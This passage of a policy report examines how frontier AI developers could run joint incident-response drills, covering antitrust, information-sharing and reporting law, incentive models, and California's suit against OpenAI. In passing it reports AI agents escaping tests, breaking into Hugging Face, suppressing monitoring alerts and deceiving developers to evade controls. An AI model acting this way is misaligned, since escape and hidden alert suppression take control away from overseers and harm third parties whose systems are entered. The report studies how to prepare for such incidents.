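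The confidentiality rules should include two exceptions from the start. First, if a real problem comes to light, anyone should be free to tell a potential victim what it needs to protect itself, without naming the source. Second, companies cannot use confidentiality promises to silence whistleblowers. California law bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop the staff who manage these risks from reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and companies would send those same staff to an exercise.

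### What competition law forbids

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Competitors can also face liability for exchanging sensitive information, such as future prices or release dates, because each can then adjust its plans to the other's without a formal agreement. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages.

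Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to AI developers and finds that a joint pause is the form of cooperation most open to legal challenge. He considers four versions proposed by other researchers. A company that stops by itself when its model shows dangerous abilities has made no agreement, so there is little to challenge. If several companies sign a contract to stop whenever one company's model fails a test, a court could well treat the contract as a plain limit on output. Having one outside auditor test every company's models and tell the others when to stop gives the companies a better argument but does not remove the problem. The companies are legally safe if a law requires the pause.

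Sharing reports of incidents and near-misses is much less risky. Felstead thinks it unlikely to raise serious concerns, and expects most safety cooperation to survive the rule of reason if somebody challenged it. A response drill is mostly this sort of exchange, but players could easily wander into something worse:

| What the players do | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Swap duty numbers, server addresses and times of events | Very low | The facts are technical and say nothing about business plans |
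| Describe how an agent got out | Low | Safe unless it reveals what an unreleased model can do |
| Decide separately to stop testing at a shared contractor | Low | Each company acts alone |
| Promise one another that nobody will resume until all are satisfied | High | It resembles an agreement to limit output |
| Agree to stop hiring the contractor | High | It resembles a group boycott |
| Explain that tests must restart because a launch is due in March | High | A release date is a competitive secret |

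The fourth and fifth entries are worth rehearsing because they would come naturally. Four developers had trouble with Irregular's tests in 2026, and if their security chiefs had met that August, somebody would surely have suggested that they all take their business elsewhere. Lowtide's last inject, in which Birch wants its tests back because of a product launch, is harmless only if the launch is invented. A real developer in Birch's position could practise the lawful version, in which Pike sends every customer the same warning and each customer decides alone when to return and records its reasons.

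In 2014 the US antitrust authorities, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a note by practising lawyers, explains that the agencies meant technical material, such as the signature of an attack or a defence against it, not prices, customers, costs or plans. In 2000 the Justice Department had already told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for power companies to exchange cyber threat information.

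Most of the information Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare in July was of this kind. The statement covers less of what developers might want to discuss about models, because the pace of development, new abilities and release timing are central to competition. It binds only the agencies that wrote it, so states and private plaintiffs can still sue, though a judge may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive.

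### The waiver and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI expressed support the same day, though OpenAI's Sam Altman did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money.

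The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own, as the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit over ‘illegal agreement’ on slowdown* reports. They object to companies agreeing to slow down, so the complaint doesn't seem to cover incident drills. Public statements of support for a slowdown are also weak evidence of an agreement, since the Supreme Court has held that companies behaving alike is not enough to show one. Still, the plaintiffs built their case on essays, social media posts and a July statement by staff at several labs, and they would be much more interested in a closed meeting between the same companies. The best protection is an agenda, a script and a lawyer's record showing that nobody discussed the pace of AI development.

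Officials were unenthusiastic about a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was friendlier. He offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern and said the department was considering whether to update the 2014 statement for AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that no lab had yet asked for a meeting. This may suggest that the labs did not believe the law was stopping them from talking.

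OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller developer Cohere, said that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under the protection of a waiver.

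Gomez was talking about regulation, but a version of his objection applies to exercises. If only the largest companies may join, and courts or customers later treat attendance as a sign of diligence, excluded firms will have a grievance and perhaps a legal claim. Published criteria for joining would solve most of this problem.

Antitrust specialists mostly share the officials' view. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance, for example through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber published a selection of unsigned answers and no tally, so they show the range of opinion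 better than how common each view is.

One panellist doubted that a court applying the rule of reason may weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited a 1978 case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous engineering, and the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument. If the panellist is right, developers who agree to slow down cannot rely on safety as a defence, and Felstead's optimism about the rule of reason should be read more narrowly. A drill should be legally safe either way, because it takes nothing off the market and its organisers never have to argue that safety justified a loss of competition.

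Several proposals aim to make the law clearer. Felstead favours a draft law under which exchanging information or assistance about a "frontier model risk" would not break antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and exfiltration by Chinese companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the antitrust agencies to include safe harbours for AI safety in their new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024 and were still working on replacements in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No guidance specific to AI safety seems to have appeared by early December.

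Organisers could already send the Justice Department their ground rules and a sample script and ask for a business review letter. An exercise suits that procedure unusually well because everything the players will do is written down beforehand. Registering the programme as joint research might add a little protection, since a 1993 law limits damages against registered ventures to the actual loss. But that law requires a contract and excludes agreements about marketing or distribution, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* rates its protection as only partial for companies that want to slow development together. Neither step would bind the British or EU competition authorities.

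### Keeping shared information out of other hands

The strongest legal protection for shared information in the United States is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not to be confused with the agency CISA). It covers the signs of a threat and the defences that companies share with one another, as well as reports to JCDC, the agency's industry group. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists an antitrust exemption and confidential treatment of business information among the Act's protections. The antitrust exemption extends to "assistance relating to the prevention, investigation, or mitigation" of a threat, so it could plausibly cover a joint rehearsal too. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* notes that the Act also limits companies' liability and lets them share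 a document without losing its legal privilege. Agencies may not use what a company shares to bring an enforcement action over its lawful activities.

The Act probably covers an escaped agent that logs in to a university's computers with a stolen password, as well as the log entries that reveal it. Congress wrote the Act with hackers in mind, but defined a threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a computer system or its data. The definition does not mention a human attacker or malicious intent. Coverage of other control incidents is more doubtful. An agent that makes unapproved payments with access its operator gave it may not have harmed any system's security. The Act does not cover a model that gives someone help with a biological weapon. A developer's lawyer would have to decide quickly whether an incident is covered before the developer shared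 information about it.

The Act has also lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026, when Congress renewed it retroactively. It now runs until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Government funding expires the same day, and International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that lawmakers were still negotiating another stopgap at the start of December. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not taken up its own version by early November.

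A long-term renewal has support from both parties and from industry, but Senator Rand Paul has held it up because he wants changes to protect free speech. Industry groups warned in July that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearing house in which companies and agencies find and patch software flaws, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). An exercise held during a gap would still be lawful, but participants could not count on Congress to protect them retroactively a second time, so it would be safer for organisers to keep real threat data out of it.

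Officials' notes could also become public, because anybody may request a US agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The 2015 Act exempts threat information from such requests, but not everything an official might write down in an exercise, such as a remark that one company's lawyer took an hour to approve a call. To withhold that remark, the agency would have to treat it as confidential commercial information, and the person requesting it could dispute this in court. Britain has a similar law with similar exceptions. FIRST states that its colour labels are not meant to affect such laws, so marking notes AMBER does not ensure that they stay private. It is easier for officials to take home only the invented script and the list of phone numbers, and for the companies to keep the assessments.

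In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and an after-action report is an obvious one to request. Lawyers sometimes try to shield such reports by commissioning them in preparation for litigation. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, a federal court in Virginia made the bank hand over its outside investigators' report, partly because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons. A report on a routine drill would be even harder to protect.

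Imagine that a report written in May records that a company cannot stop its agents at weekends. If nobody has fixed this by October, when an agent spends a Saturday inside a hospital's network, the hospital's lawyers will have proof that the company knew. A nervous company might conclude that nobody should write anything down, but then nobody would fix anything either. The better protection is to record each weakness as a task with a date, do the task, and keep the evidence. (Antitrust lawyers want good records for their own reasons, so a company that destroys its notes to please one set of lawyers will upset the other.)

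Handing the notes to outsiders does not solve this, since courts and agencies can demand documents from them as well. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion blog hostile to the big labs, reports that on 30 September the FTC disclosed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclose and contain agent incidents, and that it plans to send formal demands to the evaluator METR too. No stronger source seems to confirm this. If the report is right, an independent facilitator's notes are no safer from such demands than a company's.

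Congress went further in the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which bars litigants from demanding a company's report to CISA or drafts written only for that purpose. Legislators could give after-action reports the same protection, but a victim such as the hospital would then lose its best evidence. A fair version might protect a report only if the company had carried out the corrections on time.

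In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which it had set up in 2006 so that companies could discuss their weak points with officials in private. Federal law generally requires groups that advise an agency to announce their meetings, admit the public and keep minutes, but the council was exempt from those rules.

An exercise probably doesn't need it. Players who rehearse a phone call with an official are not advising anyone or making recommendations as a group. The risk arises afterwards, if an agency convened the players and they jointly write down what the government should change. NERC could publish its requests about drones after GridEx because it is a private body reporting on its own exercise. AI companies could do the same, or each could write to the government separately.

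### When a company has to report

Some disclosures are compulsory. Three sets of rules matter most to frontier developers, apart from ordinary cyber-reporting and privacy laws:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027, under amendments agreed after its signing | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
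| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services | The state, with a new oversight office in its financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What counts | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | Much the same as California | "Serious incidents", such as death, disrupted infrastructure or major harm to property |
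| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |

Developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its reporting deadlines are the most detailed. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. Meta has not, but the Act's own reporting duty still applies to it.

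California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if somebody dies or is hurt as a result. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' behaviour met the deception clause, since OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking but not escape. The European code seems to fit the case better. If the break-in counted as a serious breach there, the five days for reporting it would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its own model to the intrusion.

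An invented incident triggers none of these duties, and neither does hearing about a rival's real one, because developers report on their own models. A drill could still lead to a reporting deadline. If the facilitator asks every team to search its real logs for an invented server address, and one team finds a genuine intrusion from March, California's fifteen days would begin that day because they run from discovery. Anthropic's search of its old test runs in July found real incidents in much the same way. Planners can avoid this by supplying invented logs, but they should consider that doing so would also prevent the team from finding the March intrusion, which would be the most useful result of the exercise.

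These three laws generally do not require companies to report weaknesses, which are different from incidents. But California also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical incidents. Suppose a company promises in its framework that it can shut down any model within an hour, and the drill shows that it needs a day. The company has nothing to report, but it has to improve its shutdown or correct its framework, because it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

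The Frontier Model Forum wants information sharing kept separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that if joining a sharing group exposed members to reporting duties, they would share less, and the group would lose the early warnings it was set up to collect. The Forum also warns that broad definitions of what must be reported would overwhelm authorities with trivial reports, and that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports written before anyone knew the cause. An exercise therefore needs a written agreement on what the officials present will do if a participant accidentally reveals something real. A sensible rule is that a remark made during the exercise never counts as a formal report and never excuses the company from making one.

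The Forum speaks for companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in keeping the duties light. The case for compulsory reporting rests on what happened when disclosure was optional. Google's cases at Irregular stayed out of public view for seven weeks until a newspaper found them, and the more embarrassing an incident is, the less willing a company usually is to disclose it. If every company must report, no company is put at a disadvantage by being the only one to disclose. Compulsory reporting also lets a single authority notice that several companies' troubles began at the same contractor, which no developer could see from its own logs. One of the Chamber's experts went further and argued that the government should regulate in advance because the main developers had already shown that their incentives do not favour safety.

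The two positions are closer than they sound. The European code addresses the complaint about hasty reports by splitting them into a short first notice, updates while the problem lasts, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California addresses the complaint about trivial reports with a threshold so high that it may exclude most of the incidents in 2026. Near-misses will probably come to light only if companies share them voluntarily, but a legal duty is the only dependable way to learn about incidents that a company would rather not disclose.

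Organisers could find out how the rules work together with little extra effort. Two hours into a game like Lowtide, they could give Alder's lawyer the real Californian and European reporting forms and ask for first drafts based on the invented facts. The lawyer would have to decide which reporting deadlines had started to run, and when. Birch's and Cedar's lawyers could do the same separately. The facilitator could then check whether the companies had described the same incident.

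## Why would a developer take part, and why might it stay away?

The law leaves frontier developers a fair amount of room to rehearse incidents together, but they don't seem to have used it much since CISA's two tabletops in 2024. This may be because a good drill helps many people a little, while the burden falls on the companies that take part.

### Why companies prepare too little

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that economic incentives explain a gap in developers' published safety policies. The policies deal mostly with prevention, such as tests for dangerous abilities and promises to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. They include little about what companies, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention failed. If a developer learns to warn a hospital within an hour, the hospital, its patients, the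 government and even the developer's rivals benefit, but only the developer pays for the engineers' time. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, and people tend to buy too little of it because each can enjoy what others have paid for.

Mengesha adds some reasons specific to companies. A company that keeps its plans vague has more bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A written trigger, such as a promise to stop all tests if an agent gets online, removes managers' discretion just when they may want it. Monitoring also needs constant upkeep. Without it, a warning system becomes a periodic check that warns nobody in time, and its budget becomes harder to defend.

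To show how cooperation can collapse, Mengesha cites an experiment about climate change. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students played for real money in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each to put into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player 5 cents, but if the pool fell short of a target, every player lost €15. A group needed about 150 chips and could buy only 100 at the lower price, so it had to buy some at €1 too. Players announced nonbinding pledges before deciding what to give.

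| What players knew about the target | Groups out of ten that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 for certain, and 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

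The sudden break between the second and third rows follows from the prices. Suppose the group will have enough chips to be safe if the last player buys a full share. If the target lies in a range ten chips wide, each chip that player doesn't buy adds a one-in-ten chance of losing €15, which costs €1.50 on average and saves only €1. If the range is twenty chips wide, the average cost is 75 cents, so not buying the chip saves money (the lost 5 cents changes neither result). Every player can make the same calculation, so contributions collapse.

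Mengesha overstates the result slightly by writing that cooperation also collapses when the consequences of crossing a threshold are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg report this effect only for uncertainty about the threshold's location. Cooperation does not always collapse under uncertainty, either. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a similar game with 750 people in groups of five. Uncertainty reduced contributions when players had to give up about three-quarters of their money to reach the expected target, but not when half was enough.

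AI developers also face an uncertain target, since nobody knows how much preparation would keep the next escaped agent from causing a disaster. Any one company can therefore tell itself that its own half-day drill would make no difference. But a drill takes a tiny share of a large developer's resources, so if the newer result carries over from students to companies, cooperation on drills should be easier than cooperation on slower development, for example. Mengesha also applies the experiment to a doubt that the students' game did not test, whether the other companies will respond at all. That doubt is still a plausible reason for companies to hold back, and a joint exercise reduces it directly, because each developer learns in an afternoon whether its rivals respond when called.

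### A game with four developers

In an invented example, four developers are each considering a joint exercise. Taking part costs a company 3 and benefits each of the four, including itself, by 1. The table shows one company's result, depending on how many of the other three take part.

| Other companies that join | It stays away | It joins | It joins and also gains 2.5 privately |
|---|---|---|---|
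| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |

If all four companies join the exercise, each gains 1, for a total of 4, and if none joins, each gets nothing. But whatever the others do, a company does better by 2 if it stays away, so none joins. If just one stays away, it gains 3 while the other three only break even.

Now suppose the law requires every company to test its response plan once a year, and a joint exercise meets the requirement. A company that joins saves the 2.5 that its own test would cost, so joining beats staying away by 0.5 in every row, and all four companies join. Any private gain above 2 would be enough to bring them in. American utilities get roughly this kind of credit for taking part in GridEx.

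Credit can also attract companies that contribute little. A company might send one lawyer for the afternoon, at a cost of 0.5, and add only 0.1 to everyone's benefit. It would still gain 2.1 more than by staying away, whereas a company that sent its full incident team would gain only 0.5 more. The organisers would need to base credit on something harder to fake, such as the real duty engineer taking part and proof that last year's corrections are finished.

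The game leaves out a good deal, including the fact that developers deal with one another repeatedly. They could agree to end the series if any company skips a session. A company that skips would then get 3 instead of 1 for that session and nothing afterwards, so attending is the better choice if the chance of another exercise is more than two in three. The threat is not fully credible, because ending the series would also punish the companies that attended. Skipping could also affect a company's reputation, since everyone would notice an absence among six companies, though it is hard to say whether customers would care.

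An accident at one developer can also hurt the rest directly. In September the attorney general of California, Rob Bonta, and colleagues from both parties asked Congress to regulate large developers, citing incidents at several of them (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX together and asked for a halt to further development. A company that expects to be harmed by its rivals' accidents has more to gain from helping them prepare. If its own benefit from taking part rose from 1 to more than 3, it would join without a reward. A few of the largest developers may already be close to that point, but a smaller, lesser-known one probably isn't.

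### What a company gains

The best-supported benefit for a developer is learning whom to contact during an incident. CISA's organiser said in 2024 that the exercise had helped both sides do this, and the slow exchanges between OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026 suggest that such contacts are useful.

Developers may also gain early warning, though there is less evidence for this. In August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for confidential reports of incidents and near-misses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine, in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that he expects near-misses to be the most valuable part, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. Companies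 that plan a drill together would have a reason to exchange such reports, since they need scenarios.

Taking part may also give a company influence over the rules. The Frontier Model Forum recently published a framework for rating how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon and Anthropic, which helped develop it, publicly endorsed it. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, those three companies are also planning a standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Standards need numbers, such as how quickly a developer should warn a third party whose computers its agent has entered, and joint exercises are one of the few ways to get them. A company that stayed away might later have to meet a deadline that its rivals had met easily in exercises.

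Goodwill is the least certain benefit of taking part. In August, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling for a "collective response" to AI-powered cyberattacks. The signatories asked frontier developers for "significant funding" but, as The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) pointed out, named no amount. Signing takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of commitment. Spending an afternoon of the incident team's time on an exercise would be better evidence, but the public can credit a company only for exercises it hears about, and the frankest exercises are closed.

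### What it costs

No developer seems to have published what an exercise costs. Exercise Lowtide, an invented example, would take about thirty people half a day each, or fifteen working days in total, plus some months of part-time planning. That is trivial for a company of this size, but several of the thirty would be among the few people who handle real incidents, and their managers would rather have them working on the next release.

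Companies also worry about showing their weaknesses, and some strongly resist disclosing information to outsiders. California's law AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the law in federal court. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak and destroying its trade secrets, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and the case is now on appeal. A company that objects to publishing a summary is unlikely to let competitors measure how quickly its engineers respond to an incident.

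The remaining costs are lawsuits and headlines, and OpenAI's experience in November gives a good idea of both.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a whole community. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims.

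The state's lawyers relied heavily on OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the fifth paragraph of the complaint includes that number. Bonta also cited OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A lawyer who reads the complaint will hesitate to let a client record what went wrong in a drill.

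The number also made headlines. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the other 79 sound like break-ins too. IBTimes UK explains that the company had reported the cases itself and that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A company that defined "incident" more narrowly, or counted less carefully, would have reported a smaller number.

But the state also faults OpenAI for saying too little. It claims the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might produce a fuller account of what happened, because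 the state can demand OpenAI's documents. A company therefore can't rely on silence to keep its weaknesses out of court.

The state's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and did not follow its own internal policies. A drill in May might have shown that OpenAI's staff would let a test continue after an alarm, as they did on 27 June. The record of that drill would have helped the company in court if it had then changed its rules, and the state if it had not. The legal risk of a drill therefore depends largely on whether the company intends to fix what it finds.

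The four-developer game can include this liability risk. For a company that expects to fix every problem the exercise finds, the cost stays at 3 and the credit of 2.5 is enough to make joining worthwhile. For a company that doubts it will follow up, the risk of a damaging document might add 1 to the cost, and it would then do 0.5 worse by joining than by staying away, even with the credit. Liability would therefore tend to discourage the companies that most need the practice.

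There is little evidence that California punished OpenAI for its candour. Google published much less about its own incidents and was not named in this suit, but OpenAI's agents did much more than Google's. Anthropic, which also published its cases quickly, is not a defendant either. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. If every major lab does have the problem, the others should expect similar questions. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records.

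### Who would probably be missing

An exercise for members of the Frontier Model Forum would leave out some important companies. The Forum admits firms that can show they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Small developers cannot meet that test, and some large ones, such as SpaceXAI, have not joined. SpaceXAI is unlikely to volunteer because it would rather litigate than disclose, but its absence would matter if its agents escaped or if another party's agents used its models.

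Chinese developers would almost certainly be missing from a first exercise. Mengesha notes that rivalry between states makes governments and companies reluctant to share assessments or admit weaknesses. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, neither the United States nor China signed when leaders of 30 countries called this autumn for tighter control of frontier AI, including shared reporting of serious incidents. The scenario can still include Chinese models. A facilitator could play the foreign developer and might leave some requests unanswered, since the real developer might not respond.

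Publishers of downloadable models can stop offering a model, but they cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded, so most of the containment steps in a normal exercise do not apply to them. This is a good reason to invite a publisher, because in a scenario where an agent runs on a downloaded model, the players would find that no company can revoke the agent's access and that they need help from whoever owns the computers it runs on. The publisher could still explain how the model tends to behave and warn the sites that distribute it.

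SAFE may be a better way to reach these companies than the Forum, because its drafters want the same process for open and proprietary systems and do not want any single vendor to control its findings. Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Becomes The Newest Member Of Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI* reports that Amazon has joined the alliance behind SAFE and that Microsoft is a member. Both companies also belong to the Forum and could share lessons between the two groups if the Forum's sharing agreement allowed it.

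### Ways to change the balance

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry as a remedy. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The plans would be dated and follow a standard format so that the authority could compare them and look for gaps.

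Suppose that Alder, one of the developers in Lowtide, files a plan to stop a test as soon as its contractor, Pike, confirms a fault. Pike files a plan to look for a fault as soon as a customer stops a test. Each plan sounds sensible, but together they leave the agent running because each company waits for the other. Someone could find this conflict in ten minutes by comparing the two plans, without an exercise. But the plans wouldn't reveal that Cedar's lawyer will hesitate for an hour, which is why Mengesha counts regular tabletop exercises among the minimum requirements for a registry.

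Mengesha suggests encouraging companies to file plans by rewarding good ones with lighter regulation, access to publicly owned computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Mengesha also admits that organisations may file detailed plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. In its suit, California is already using OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its internal policies against it, so a company's lawyers would probably cut a filed plan down to promises the company could not break. Lawyers would also want to check that matching promises to stop testing did not look like an antitrust violation.

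The simplest reward is procurement preference. A government that buys a lot of AI could favor suppliers that took part in an exercise in the past year. This requires no new authority over developers, but it wouldn't influence companies that don't sell to that government, which would include most Chinese developers and anyone who gives models away. The reward should depend on attendance and completed corrections, never on scores, because companies would resist difficult scenarios if a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars depended on a good result.

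A safe harbour, which is a legal promise that certain conduct or records will not count against a company, lowers the legal cost of taking part. In the game, removing the extra legal cost of 1 would bring the doubtful company back. The state's own complaint contains an argument for a safe harbour, because Bonta's lawyers want companies to be open with regulators so that experts can analyse loss-of-control incidents and prevent them. An attorney general who believes that could promise not to use a drill's records in court, as long as the company had made its corrections on time. But a promise from California would not bind other states, the federal government or private plaintiffs.

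Insurers could in principle charge less to developers that rehearse, much as they do for homes with burglar alarms. They would first need evidence of how far rehearsals reduce losses, and almost none exists. Mengesha suggests a stricter version, in which a company puts up a bond and loses it if it fails to act when one of its declared triggers occurs. This would make promises expensive to break, but it would also discourage ambitious ones. If Alder promised to warn a victim within 60 minutes, took 86 as it did in Lowtide, and lost its bond, it would set a longer deadline next time, such as 24 hours.

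### Should exercises stay voluntary?

People speak more freely when they have chosen to attend and nobody is there to inspect them. In a voluntary session, an engineer might admit that nobody knows how to reach the cloud provider at night, which is the kind of problem the exercise is meant to find. In a compulsory one, the same engineer would probably have rehearsed with the legal department beforehand. Voluntary exercises can also start at once and change as quickly as the technology does. They suit the current mood in Washington too. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump. Mengesha argues that a voluntary scheme should be compared with having no scheme at all, and that an imperfect one that starts soon is better than a perfect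 one that starts late.

The main objection to voluntary exercises is that the companies with the most to hide can decline to take part, and those that do take part can lose interest whenever a product launch is due. Making the exercises compulsory would remove the worry about competition, since no company falls behind by spending time on drills if its rivals must do the same. Legitimacy is also a concern, because if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set their own standards without government oversight, as they reportedly plan to, outsiders cannot insist on a hard test.

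The two sides would disagree less if the law required testing but not joint exercises. A government could require each large developer to test its incident plan every year, set how rigorous the test must be, and let a joint exercise count towards the duty. Joining would remain voluntary, and developers that stayed away would still have to test their plans. This seems better than either a purely voluntary scheme or compulsory attendance, because it gives each developer a private reason to take part without forcing any of them to reveal weaknesses to a competitor. It would not bring in companies outside the law's reach.

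SpaceXAI might also challenge such a law in court. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation opposes the company's existing challenge, warns that a broad ruling in its favour could endanger nearly any law that compels disclosure. A duty to hold a drill and keep a record of it would probably be easier to defend than a duty to publish the results, because it requires action rather than speech. Legislators who wanted both could put them in separate clauses, so that a court could strike down the publication clause and leave the drill requirement in place.

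## Who could convene the exercises, and can they cross borders?

Someone has to invite frontier developers to an exercise, write the rules, run it and keep the records, whether participation is voluntary or legally required. Trade bodies and central banks do this in electricity and finance. AI has no obvious equivalent, and the American agencies that might do it changed a great deal in 2026.

### CISA after the cuts

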